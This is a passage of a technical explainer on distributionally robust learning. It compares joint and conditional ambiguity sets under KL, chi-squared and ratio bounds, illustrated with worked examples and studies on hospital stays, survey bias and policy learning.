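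where P is the joint distribution behind the records and D is an f-divergence, one of a family of distances built from ratios of probabilities. The family includes total variation, KL and the chi-squared divergence. This approach is called unconditional robust risk minimisation. With the chi-squared divergence (half the mean squared deviation of the ratio from 1), the worst-case risk has the dual form

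$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\sqrt{1+2r}\,\big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]\big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\},$$

where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Records with a loss below η drop out of the expectation, so training concentrates on the records with the highest losses, whichever context they come from.

Unlike a conditional set, a joint set allows costly contexts to become more common. For the two kinds of parcel, with a total variation radius of 0.4, the worst-case cost was £3.75 with a per-context radius and £5.10 with an average radius. With a joint set, it is £5.55. Late B parcels, the most costly outcome, make up 15% of deliveries under the reference distribution and 55% in the joint worst case, where they replace punctual deliveries. Punctual B parcels account for only 35% of deliveries, so at least 5% of deliveries must change from punctual A parcels to late B parcels. With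 an average radius, that 5% could only become late A parcels, which cost £1 each instead of £10.

### How the sets nest

The ordering of these three values is general, and for KL divergence it follows from a chain rule. The logarithm of a ratio of joint probabilities splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{Q(x,y)}{\hat P(x,y)}=\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}+\log\frac{Q(y|x)}{\hat P(y|x)},$$

where P̂(x,y) is P(x)P̂(y|x). Averaging both sides under Q gives

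$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{XY},\hat P_{XY})=\mathrm{KL}(Q_X,P_X)+\mathbb E_{X\sim Q_X}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y|X},\hat P_{Y|X}).$$

If Q leaves the frequencies of the contexts unchanged, the first term on the right is zero and the joint divergence equals the average conditional divergence. The average-radius set therefore lies inside the joint ball of the same radius. The average-radius set also contains the per-context set, so the worst-case risk of any decision rule is at least as high over the average-radius set as over the per-context set, and at least as high over the joint ball as over the average-radius set.

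By the chain rule, raising B's share of parcels from 50% to 70% uses about 0.082 of KL divergence, so a joint ball of radius 0.1 allows it with 0.018 left over. The expected cost rises from £1.55 to £2.13, even though both failure probabilities are what the model predicted.

For KL and total variation, the average-radius set is exactly the part of the joint ball with the usual P(X). The same part of a joint Wasserstein ball is larger than the average-radius set, because it also includes distributions in which neighbouring contexts swap outcomes. Suppose demand is always 20 crates at 24 degrees and 60 at 25 degrees, and the two temperatures are equally common. If the two demands are swapped, the average conditional distance is 40 crates, but the joint distance is only 1 if a degree counts the same as a crate, since moving every record by one degree produces the same result.

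### A regression with two contexts

A larger set gives a bound that holds more often, but the decision that minimises the bound can be worse. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, show this with a small regression. They worry that some people are more likely than others to enter the training data, for reasons the covariates do not record. Their conditional set limits the resulting distortion with a bias bound Γ ≥ 1:

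$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{Q(y|x)}{\hat P(y|x)}\le\Gamma\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }y.$$

The joint version applies the same limits to Q(x,y)/P̂(x,y).

The example has two contexts, 0 and 1, and context 1 occurs three quarters of the time. The outcome is 4 or −4 in context 0 and 10 or −10 in context 1, and it is positive with probability 2/3 in both contexts. The loss is squared error, and the model can make a separate prediction for each context.

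Write y for the size of the outcome and q for the probability of the positive value. A prediction h has expected loss

$$q(y-h)^2+(1-q)(y+h)^2=y^2+h^2-2(2q-1)yh,$$

which is smallest at h = (2q − 1)y. Ordinary least squares uses q = 2/3 and predicts y/3, or 1.33 in context 0 and 3.33 in context 1.

With a conditional bias bound of 1.25, the probability of the negative value can rise from 1/3 to 1.25/3, about 0.417, so q can fall to 0.583. This is the worst case for any positive prediction, and the best prediction against it is y/6, or 0.67 and 1.67 in the two contexts. With a bound of 1.5, q can fall to 0.5, which makes positive and negative outcomes equally likely, so the best prediction is 0 in both contexts. For a general bound Γ, the best prediction is y/3 − (2/3)(Γ − 1)y until it reaches zero at Γ = 1.5.

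In the joint version, the worst case distributes probability over four pairs of context and outcome.

| Context and outcome | Reference probability | Worst case, Γ = 1.25 | Worst case, Γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, outcome 10 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Context 1, outcome −10 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| Context 0, outcome 4 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| Context 0, outcome −4 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

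The errors in context 1 are larger than any in context 0, so the worst case makes context 0 as rare as the bound permits. Both of its outcomes shrink by the same factor. The positive one stays twice as likely as the negative one, and the best prediction stays at 1.33 for every Γ. In context 1 the best prediction is

$$10\Big(1-\frac{2\Gamma^2}{4\Gamma-1}\Big)$$

as long as this is positive. That gives 2.19 at Γ = 1.25 and 1.00 at Γ = 1.5.

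| Method | Context 0 | Context 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Conditional, Γ = 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Joint, Γ = 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| Conditional, Γ = 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint, Γ = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the bound exceeds about 1.43, the joint method predicts a lower value for context 1 than for context 0. Nothing in the problem justifies this reversal, since the two outcome distributions differ only in scale, and context 1 has the larger one. The joint method also gives no protection in context 0, where the sample could be just as biased.

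The differences in average squared error are modest. If outcomes are evenly split in both contexts, the error at Γ = 1.5 is 80.2 for the joint predictions and 79 for the conditional ones. If the sample was unbiased, the error is 79 for the conditional predictions, 74.3 for the joint ones and 70.2 for least squares. At the same Γ, the conditional method gives up at least as much accuracy on an unbiased sample as the joint method, but it protects every context.

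Comparing the methods at the same Γ is slightly unfair to the conditional method, because Sahoo and colleagues expect it to need a smaller bound. Suppose a survey includes half as many people without a degree as it should, but those it includes are typical of that group. The joint set then needs a Γ of at least 2 to include the true population. If education is a covariate, the conditional set needs only Γ = 1.

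Two simulations by the same researchers show when the choice between the conditional and joint methods matters. In one, x ranges from 0 to 10. Below 6, about 80% of outcomes lie near √x and the rest near 4√x + 1. Above 6, outcomes are equally likely to lie near 10 or −10. The conditional method moves its predictions below 6 towards the rarer band and leaves those above 6 unchanged. The joint method hardly moves any of its predictions, because its worst case makes values of x above 6 more common, and changing the predictions there doesn't help. In the other simulation, losses have much the same distribution at every x, and the two methods behave alike.

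### The argument for fixing the covariates

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues for conditional sets on the ground that data can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift. Sahoo and colleagues make the same argument, which has four premises.

*The covariates of the new setting are available before the outcomes.* A hospital that adopts a risk model from elsewhere knows its patients' ages and test results on the day they arrive, but not how long they will stay. Sahoo and colleagues claim only that having this knowledge is realistic in some settings. Duchi and Namkoong, by contrast, consider it typical that nobody knows the new distribution before the model is in use or can collect data from it.

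*Reweighting corrects a known change in covariates.* If Q(X) replaces P(X) and P(Y|X) stays the same, then

$$\mathbb E_Q\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)=\mathbb E_P\Big[\frac{Q(X)}{P(X)}\,\ell(\pi(X),Y)\Big].$$

In the dry summer, the ice cream shop weights each past sunny day by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each rainy day by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and finds its new average cost of £6 without any new sales records. Reweighting works only for contexts that occur in the old data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that P(Y|X) is arbitrary in a context with probability zero, so the size of its shift there is undefined. If no past day was hotter than 35 degrees, reweighting cannot show what happens at 38. A conditional set does not solve this problem either, because its reference distribution at 38 degrees is an extrapolation.

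Without outcomes from the new setting, no data can reveal a change in P(Y|X). For example, two towns with identical weather forecasts but different tastes in ice cream look the same until the first sales come in. This premise is hard to dispute, but it no longer applies once outcomes arrive.

*Worst-case protection makes decisions more conservative, so it should cover only what cannot be measured.* Wang and colleagues say that protecting against distributions that cannot occur under concept shift wastes the budget. This assumes that someone measures and corrects the covariate shift. Suppose the delivery firm uses a per-context radius of 0.4 and B's share of parcels grows unnoticed from 50% to 90%. The expected cost can then reach 0.1 × £0.50 + 0.9 × £7 = £6.35, above the certificate of £3.75. The separate bounds of £0.50 and £7 for the two kinds of parcel still hold.

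Estimation is also harder with a conditional set, because the multipliers become unknown functions of the context instead of single numbers, but this need not slow learning. Wang and colleagues study the choice among actions, such as treatments, with a KL radius in every context. They show that their learned rule approaches the best robust rule in its class at a rate of 1/√n in the number of records n, even when the multiplier estimates converge more slowly.

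### When the frequencies of contexts do not matter

For many problems, a conditional method with a per-context radius needs no correction for covariate shift. A change in P(X) alters the weights in the per-context objective but not the worst case in any context, so if the model can choose a decision for each context separately, the weights don't affect the best choice. Sahoo and colleagues prove that, for their set, a single rule is optimal for every new covariate distribution that introduces no contexts absent from the training data and makes none rarer by more than some fixed factor. In the regression above, the conditional predictions of 0.67 and 1.67 are the best whether context 1 occurs three quarters of the time or one quarter.

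This independence requires a separate limit for each context. An average radius sets one limit that all contexts share, so the frequency of one context can change the best decision in another. When half of its parcels were B, the delivery firm planned to decline the 40p guaranteed service for A parcels, because the worst case used most of the shared limit on B. If only a fifth are B and A parcels are otherwise unchanged, more of the limit is left for A. The failure probability for A can then rise to 0.425, which makes the service worth buying.

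It also fails for restricted models. Suppose the regression must make the same prediction c in both contexts. At a conditional bias bound of 1.25, the worst case still puts a probability of 0.583 on the positive value in each context, and the best c is a sixth of the average outcome size:

$$c=\tfrac16\big(0.75\times10+0.25\times4\big)\approx1.42.$$

If context 1 made up only a quarter of cases, c would be 0.92. A straight line or a small decision tree has the same problem. Sahoo and colleagues address it by weighting each record by Q(X)/P(X), which requires the new covariate distribution. They regard this limitation as inherent in any set that restricts only P(Y|X).

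### What joint and covariate-only sets are good for

A joint set is suitable when the model is restricted and the distribution of new covariates is unknown. It also protects groups that the data do not identify. If a hidden group makes up a share α of the population, no combination of context and outcome can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the population. The mean loss over the share α of records with the highest losses is therefore an upper bound on the group's expected loss, whoever its members are. This matters, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, because American lenders may not ask applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

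A per-context set can miss such a group. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of all patients but only 2% of those under 30. Any combination of covariates and outcome is at most 5 times as common in the group as in the whole population, so a joint set with a limit of 5 includes the group's distribution. But among patients under 30, an outcome can be 50 times as likely in the group as among all patients of that age, and a conditional set with a limit of 5 in every context excludes this case.

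The protection reduces average performance. In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, the reduction was moderate, and results on difficult groups improved.

If hidden groups differ only in their covariates, a joint set is larger than necessary. Duchi and colleagues instead hold P(Y|X) fixed and vary P(X) over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the total. The worst-case risk is then the mean over the share α of contexts with the highest expected loss. For the shop that orders 60 crates in sun and 20 in rain, with α = 0.2, the worst fifth of days that can be picked from the forecast alone are rainy, with an expected loss of £24. The joint set effectively allows days to be picked after demand is known, so the worst fifth includes every day with a loss, and its mean loss is £60.

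Noise widens this gap, which Duchi and colleagues illustrate by fitting a line through the origin using absolute error. For 85% of records, x is between 0 and 1 and the outcome is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the other 15%, x is between −1 and 0 and the outcome is exactly −x. A slope of 1 suits the majority, with a mean error of 0.80, but the minority's mean error is 1. A flat line reduces the minority's error to 0.5 and raises the majority's to 0.92. The joint worst case concentrates on records with large errors, which are mostly noisy ones from the majority, and overstates the risk to any real group. The covariate-only version averages out the noise before ranking contexts.

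However, this requires estimating the expected loss in each context, and most datasets contain each context only once. Duchi and colleagues either collect repeated labels for the same item or assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with the covariates. Under smoothness, their error bound shrinks slowly in high dimensions. At best it falls as n to the power −1/(d + 1), where n is the sample size and d is the number of covariates, so with ten covariates halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. They get better results in practice and suspect that the bound overstates the error.

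Using the covariate-only set also means assuming that P(Y|X) is the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues doubt that this holds when predicting whether an offender will reoffend, because unrecorded income or location may matter. A set can also limit shifts in the covariate distribution and shifts in P(Y|X) separately. Wang and colleagues credit Mu and colleagues (2022) with a method that does this, but it applies only when the covariates take finitely many values.

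### How common concept shift is

The case for a conditional set depends on how often P(Y|X) changes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind. They also observed that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that conclusions about which algorithms work can fail when P(Y|X) changes. The finding about prevalence rests on the shifts in those five datasets, and the large number of configurations does not make it broader.

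Later work has focused on measuring the two shifts, which involves the difficulties described earlier. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* uses separate approximate distances for covariate and concept shift, and adds label shift, a change in the overall frequency of outcomes. Label shift results from the other two, because P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine how often each outcome occurs. Chen and Xia propose a measure of concept shift that works even when the old and new contexts do not overlap. It pairs old contexts with nearby new ones and averages the distance between their outcome distributions. However, the measure can be positive when no conditional distribution has changed. If all the old days were cool and all the new ones hot, it would count the ordinary effect of temperature on demand as concept shift.

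*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses the more practical question of how much each shift contributes to a fall in performance and what to do about it. In its case studies, models predict employment from census data. The remedies include reweighting, finding and recording a missing covariate, and collecting new data from the target population. Recording the missing covariate can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. For example, once the ice cream shop includes school holidays as a covariate, August no longer changes P(Y|X), so the shop doesn't need a worst case to cover that change.

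The latest revision of Liu and colleagues' study, from August 2025 and now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, is much less encouraging for robust methods than the earlier version. It finds that the performance of robust methods varies widely between types of shift and is no better than that of ordinary methods. The class of model (such as boosted decision trees) and its settings had more effect than the ambiguity set or its radius. Frequent concept shift is therefore a reason to worry about changes in P(Y|X), but it is not evidence that training against a worst case will improve predictions.

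## Limits on how far outcome probabilities can change

The conditional set in the two-context regression kept the ratio of true to learned probability between 1/Γ and Γ for every outcome. This bound comes from a model of how a sample becomes biased. The main alternative limits the KL divergence in each context, which lets the probability of a rare outcome grow by a much larger factor. With either bound, the worst case has a dual form that standard software can minimise, but someone has to choose the size of the bound.

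### Samples biased by unrecorded traits

Suppose a health agency sends an online survey to a random selection of adults. Among adults of a given age, sex and income, a quarter have clinically significant anxiety. Of those with anxiety, 2% answer the survey, compared with 4% of those without, so the overall response rate in this group is 3.5%. The share of the group's respondents with anxiety is 0.25 × 0.02/0.035, or about 14%. A model trained on the survey will give a probability of about 14% instead of 25%, however many people answer.

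Sahoo and colleagues describe such a sample using an indicator S, which equals 1 for people who enter the data. Their assumption, conditional Γ-biased sampling, is that

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{P(S=1|X=x)}{P(S=1|X=x,Y=y)}\le\Gamma\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }y.$$

By Bayes' rule, the middle term equals Q(y|x)/P̂(y|x), where Q is the population and P̂ is the sample, so this is the same ratio bound. In the survey, the ratio is 3.5/2 = 1.75 for people with anxiety and 3.5/4 = 0.875 for the others. The bound therefore holds for any Γ of at least 1.75.

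People may fail to respond because they lack spare time, rather than because they are anxious. The survey does not record spare time, and anxious people are more likely to lack it. The ratio bound holds if response depends only on the covariates and spare time, and if, within each context, the response rate at every level of spare time is within a factor of Γ of the average. Response rates can still differ almost without limit between contexts. If nobody with severe anxiety ever answers, however, no finite Γ is large enough.

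### The loss for a ratio bound

Every distribution Q in the set gives each outcome at least 1/Γ of its reference probability. This accounts for a share 1/Γ of the total probability and leaves the rest to be distributed. In each context we can therefore write

$$Q=\frac1\Gamma\hat P+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)R,$$

where R is another distribution of outcomes. The upper limit on Q then becomes an upper limit on R:

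$$\frac{R(y|x)}{\hat P(y|x)}\le\frac{\Gamma-1/\Gamma}{1-1/\Gamma}=\Gamma+1.$$

Under this limit, the worst-case risk in a context is 1/Γ times the ordinary expected loss plus (1 − 1/Γ) times the mean loss over the 1/(Γ+1) share of cases with the highest losses.

With Γ = 2, the worst-case risk is half the mean loss plus half the mean of the worst third of losses. If the possible losses in a context are £0, £3 and £12, all equally likely, the mean is £5 and the worst-case risk is £2.50 + £6 = £8.50. The worst distribution doubles the probability of the £12 loss and halves the other two.

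One cannot find the worst third of cases by sorting the records if each context occurs only once. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that the mean of the worst share α is the minimum over a threshold a of

$$a+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E(\ell-a)_+.$$

Setting α = 1/(Γ+1) and adding the ordinary expected loss, with the weights above, gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev loss:

$$L_\Gamma(\ell,a)=\frac{\ell}{\Gamma}+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)a+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)(\ell-a)_+.$$

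In the example, a threshold of £3 gives an average of £2.50 + £1.50 + £4.50 = £8.50, which is the worst-case risk. A threshold of £0 gives £10.

To find the best threshold, suppose we raise a slightly. The second term grows at the rate 1 − 1/Γ, and the average of the third falls at the rate (Γ − 1/Γ) P(ℓ > a | X = x). The two rates are equal when

$$P(\ell>a|X=x)=\frac{1-1/\Gamma}{\Gamma-1/\Gamma}=\frac{1}{\Gamma+1}.$$

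The best threshold in a context is therefore the Γ/(Γ+1) quantile of the loss. For Γ = 3, this is the value the loss exceeds a quarter of the time.

Since each context has its own best threshold, a becomes a function of the context, and the whole problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}\,L_\Gamma\big(\ell(\pi(X),Y),\,a(X)\big).$$

This is an ordinary average over the biased sample, with no search over distributions. It is convex in the prediction and the threshold if the original loss is convex in the prediction. If a is a single number instead of a function, the same formula gives the joint version, which compares losses across contexts.

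### Training two networks

Sahoo and colleagues use one neural network for the prediction π and another for the threshold a, and train them together by gradient descent on the average of L_Γ. In the update of the prediction network, a record has weight Γ if its loss is above the current threshold for its context, and 1/Γ otherwise. The threshold moves up by an amount proportional to Γ − 1 after a loss above it and down by an amount proportional to 1 − 1/Γ after a loss below it. For Γ = 2, an upward step is twice as large as a downward one, so the threshold settles where a third of losses are above it.

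The threshold network must be flexible even if the prediction is a straight line, because the quantile of the line's errors may still vary with the covariates in a complicated way. A theorem shows that if the best robust prediction is a smooth function of the covariates, then under mild conditions the threshold is smooth too, and both can be learned at almost the same rate as in ordinary regression. The theorem applies to estimates built from polynomials or splines, not to neural networks.

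One simulation has 16 covariates and a hidden trait that adds 0.5 to the outcome. A fifth of the training records have the trait, and its frequency in the test data varies. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Trait in 20% of test records | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.148 |
| Robust, Γ = 2 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Robust, Γ = 4 | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
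| Robust, Γ = 8 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Robust, Γ = 16 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| Trained on the test distribution | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.025 |

A Γ of 8 is enough to cover the last column, where the share of records without the trait falls from 80% to 10%. The results hardly change beyond Γ = 4 because the robust predictions are by then close to the midpoint between outcomes with and without the trait, which is the safest prediction when the trait's frequency could be almost anything. This is also why they remain far from 0.025, since reaching it requires knowing that the trait has become common.

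Giving more weight to large losses can also give more weight to data errors. If a clerk types a five-day hospital stay as 50 days, the distributionally robust method gives the record extra weight, as if it might come from an under-represented group. Sahoo and colleagues point out that methods that protect against corrupted data do the opposite and reduce the influence of outliers.

### Length of stay in intensive care

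The first case study uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model uses 17 medical measurements recorded in the first 24 hours to predict how many days a patient will stay. In the 2022 version of the study, the researchers trained on the ordinary records and simulated a shift by weighting each test patient by length of stay, so that a ten-day stay counted ten times as much as a one-day stay. The baseline was a neural network trained on ordinary squared error.

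| Method | Mean squared error, no shift | Mean squared error, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.23 | 6.93 |
| Robust, Γ = 1.5 | 3.23 | 6.66 |
| Robust, Γ = 2 | 3.27 | 6.61 |
| Robust, Γ = 2.5 | 3.35 | 6.31 |
| Robust, Γ = 3 | 3.44 | 6.06 |

With Γ = 3, the error falls by about 12% on the shifted data and rises by about 7% on the unshifted data. The standard errors are about 0.25 and 0.07, so the smaller differences may be noise.

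The test shift also favours the robust method. Most stays are short and a few are long, so the largest errors come from long stays. The robust method gives these stays more weight and so predicts longer stays, and stays in the test data are in fact longer. If the hospital had instead begun to admit more patients who leave quickly, the robust predictions would probably have done worse than the ordinary ones.

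The shifted distribution may not lie in the ambiguity set. For a patient whose expected stay is three days, weighting by length of stay makes a half-day stay a sixth as likely, but Γ = 3 allows its probability to fall only to a third of its original value. The predictions still improved, but when the shifted distribution lies outside the set, the worst-case risk is not guaranteed to bound the risk under that distribution.

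In a later version of the study, the researchers resampled the 7,045 training patients by length of stay to create biased training sets, and held out 7,829 patients for testing. They added the joint version of the method and XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees, as baselines.

### From an online survey to a telephone survey

The researchers created the bias themselves in the hospital study, but their second case study uses two real surveys from 2021. The training data come from the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey by the US Census Bureau with a response rate of 2–10%. The test data come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a much higher response rate. The model predicts a person's score on the PHQ-4, a four-question scale for anxiety and depression, from 44 features of the person and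 their state. The study uses 403,636 online respondents for training, 269,091 for validation and 423,807 telephone respondents for testing.

The study compared ordinary and robust training for a linear model and a neural network, with XGBoost as another baseline. A linear model should benefit from weights that correct for covariate shift, so the researchers also tested a weighted version of the robust method. They trained a decision tree to predict which of the two surveys a person came from, using age, gender, education, income and race or ethnicity. Each person's weight is f/(1 − f), where f is the tree's estimated probability that the person came from the telephone survey.

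In 2021, the telephone survey measured how common significant anxiety and depression were over the past 30 days instead of using the PHQ-4. To convert one measure to the other, the researchers fitted a non-decreasing curve to 2018 data from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio, where respondents had answered both sets of questions. Any error in this conversion looks like concept shift, as does any tendency to admit less distress to an interviewer than on a web form. A lower error on the telephone survey would therefore be evidence of robustness to a real shift, but would not show that sampling bias caused the shift.

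### The dual for a KL bound

KL sets are looser about rare outcomes. Every distribution that satisfies a ratio bound Γ lies in a KL ball of radius

$$\frac{\Gamma-1}{\Gamma+1}\log\Gamma,$$

which is about 0.23 for Γ = 2. The reverse is false, since a KL ball can contain distributions in which a very rare outcome becomes a thousand times as likely.

In the problem of choosing actions that Wang and colleagues study, Y is a reward, so the worst case in each context is the lowest expected reward over a KL ball of radius r. To find it, take any λ > 0 and let P_λ be the distribution with probabilities proportional to P̂(y|x)e^{−y/λ}, which favours low rewards. The KL divergence of Q from P_λ cannot be negative. Writing it out and multiplying by λ gives

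$$\mathbb E_Q[Y]\ \ge\ -\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-Y/\lambda}\,\big|\,X=x\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P).$$

For any Q in the ball, the last term is at least −λr, so each λ gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The highest of these bounds is the worst-case expected reward, and P_λ for that λ is normally the worst distribution. Under the ratio bound, the worst distribution multiplies probabilities by Γ or 1/Γ, whereas P_λ multiplies them by a factor that changes gradually with the reward.

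The best multiplier λ varies between contexts. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then λ = σ/√(2r) and the worst-case mean is μ − σ√(2r), so the robust rule favours actions with less variable rewards. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case is 0.45 standard deviations below the mean. It is 0.55 below under a ratio bound of 2, and 0.68 below under the KL ball of radius 0.23 that contains every distribution the bound allows.

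If the lowest possible reward has probability p, a distribution that makes it certain has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference. Once the radius reaches this value, the calculation changes, because the worst-case reward is then the lowest one. Wang and colleagues assume that this does not happen, but it can matter for success-or-failure rewards. At a radius of 0.2, any action with less than about an 18% chance of success has a worst-case chance of zero, so the method gives the same worst-case value to an action with a 5% chance and one with a 15% chance.

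### Learning a policy from past decisions

The data contain past contexts, the actions taken and the resulting rewards, but not the rewards other actions would have brought. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given context, past decision-makers chose actions independently of the rewards those actions would bring, and took each action with probability at least ε. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, Sahoo (2023) extends the biased-sampling model to policies and considers this criterion alongside minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best policy.

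The logarithm of an expectation is awkward to estimate because it is not an average over records. The dual used in the paper removes the logarithm by adding a second variable η:

$$G(Y;\lambda,\eta)=\lambda\exp\Big(-\frac{Y+\eta}{\lambda}-1\Big)+\eta+\lambda r.$$

The minimum of the conditional expectation of G over λ and η is minus the worst-case reward. If one simply inserted estimates of λ and η into the formula, their slow convergence would usually slow the estimated value of a policy too. The method therefore divides the records into three parts and uses each for a different step:

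1. On the first part, estimate the probability ê(a|x) that past decision-makers chose each action, and estimate λ and η by minimising the average of G.
2. On the second part, compute G for each record with these estimates, and fit a regression ĝ(x) that predicts it from the covariates.
3. On the third part, average the predictions of ĝ, corrected for their errors on records where the past action matches the policy:

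$$\hat g(X)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=\pi(X)\}}{\hat e(A|X)}\big(G-\hat g(X)\big).$$

The parts then swap roles, and minus the average of the three results is the estimated worst-case reward.

Small errors in λ and η have little effect because the true functions minimise the expected value of G, and near a minimum the value changes only in proportion to the square of the error. An error of 0.1 in the multipliers would add an error of order 0.01 to the value, about the same as the sampling error with 10,000 records. Errors in ê and ĝ are multiplied together, so one estimate can converge slowly if the other converges quickly. Under these conditions, the estimated value of a policy has an error of order 1/√n.

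A policy takes only one action in each context, so the best multipliers there depend only on that action. Learning the best policy therefore doesn't require new multipliers for every candidate policy. With three actions, three pairs of functions are enough for every policy.

Regret here means the gap between the worst-case reward of the learned policy and that of the best policy in the class Π. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − β, it is at most

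$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\Big(65+8\,\kappa(\Pi)+\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)}\Big),$$

where κ(Π) measures the complexity of the class. The paper also proves a lower bound for radii up to 0.2. For any learning method, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac1{120}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n\varepsilon}}.$$

Here D is the Natarajan dimension of the class, the largest number of contexts in which its policies can make every combination of choices between two actions. Both bounds scale as 1/√n, so no method can improve on that rate in general, and halving the regret takes about four times as much data. Their dependence on ε differs, since C grows as 1/ε. The upper bound is also too loose to be useful at moderate sample sizes. At 19,500 records, 65/√n is already 0.47, twice the highest reward in the simulation below. Regret measures only how well the method solves the robust problem, so a policy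 with almost no regret can still do badly if the radius is wrong.

### Results against a joint method

The paper's simulation has five covariates and three actions, whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Past decision-makers took the action with the highest average reward half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The benchmark is a method by Si and colleagues that protects against all joint distributions in a KL ball of the same radius. The table gives the worst-case reward over the conditional set, averaged over 50 runs.

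| Radius | Conditional, n = 7,500 | Conditional, n = 19,500 | Joint, n = 7,500 | Joint, n = 19,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.227 | 0.231 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

The conditional method should score higher in this comparison, because the table reports the quantity that it maximises. In a more informative test, Wang and colleagues generated 100 test sets with reward distributions drawn at random at a KL divergence of 0.1 from the original, and recorded the lowest average reward across them. With 19,500 training records, this was 0.217 for the conditional method, about 7% higher than the 0.202 for the joint method.

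The two methods also differ in how they correct for slowly learned multipliers, so some of the advantage may come from that difference rather than from the choice of set. More importantly, neither test includes a policy trained without robustness, so the tests don't show that the protection is worth having.

The paper also uses data from a large French experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people to intensive counselling from a public agency or from private ones. The reward is a job within six months. The conditional method again had the higher worst-case reward, measured as in the table.

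### The link to unmeasured confounding

The French experiment assigned people to programmes at random. When doctors or patients choose a treatment, some of their reasons may be missing from the records, and those reasons may also affect the outcome. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong the confounding would have to be to change a conclusion.

Sahoo and colleagues trace their ratio bound to the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed for this problem in 2006. The connection is that treated patients are a possibly biased sample of all patients. Let A = 1 for treated patients, and let Y(1) be the outcome a patient would have if treated, which the records show only for those who were. By Bayes' rule,

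$$\frac{P(Y(1)=y\,|\,X=x,A=0)}{P(Y(1)=y\,|\,X=x,A=1)}=\frac{\text{odds of treatment given }x}{\text{odds of treatment given }x\text{ and }Y(1)=y}.$$

If unrecorded reasons change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ, the right-hand side lies between 1/Γ and Γ. The distribution of untreated patients' unseen outcomes then satisfies the same ratio bound, with the distribution of treated patients' outcomes as the reference distribution.

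Suppose half the patients in some context received a drug, and 20% of them died, compared with 35% of the untreated. With Γ = 1.5, up to 30% of the untreated could have died had they taken the drug, so if everyone took it, at most 25% would die. As few as 35/1.5 = 23.3% of the treated could have died without the drug, so if nobody took it, at least 29.2% would die. The drug therefore still looks beneficial. At Γ = 1.75, both bounds are 27.5%, and the study no longer shows a benefit.

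Other researchers limit confounding in different ways. Sahoo and colleagues cite Yadlowsky and colleagues, who compare the odds of treatment for two patients with the same covariates, and Jin and colleagues, who limit the average of a convex function of the odds ratio, much as a KL ball does. Dorn and colleagues use the Rockafellar–Uryasev result to bound treatment effects.

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to find a range for an effect in the population studied, and the biased-sampling model to choose a prediction rule for a different population. The policy method of Wang and colleagues addresses only the second problem. Its KL ball covers changes in rewards after training, but the method assumes that the training data have no unmeasured confounding.

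### Choosing a bound that the data do not reveal

The most serious objection to both kinds of set is that training data cannot reveal the right bound, just as they cannot reveal a change in P(Y|X). Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work. Wang and colleagues say the same of the radius and add that their results depend on it substantially.

One way to choose Γ is to measure how much existing samples differ. With data from hospitals A and B, one can train at A, see which values of Γ work well at B, and then do the reverse. This gives a rough value for Γ, but it will be too small if the hospital that will use the model differs more from A and B than they differ from each other.

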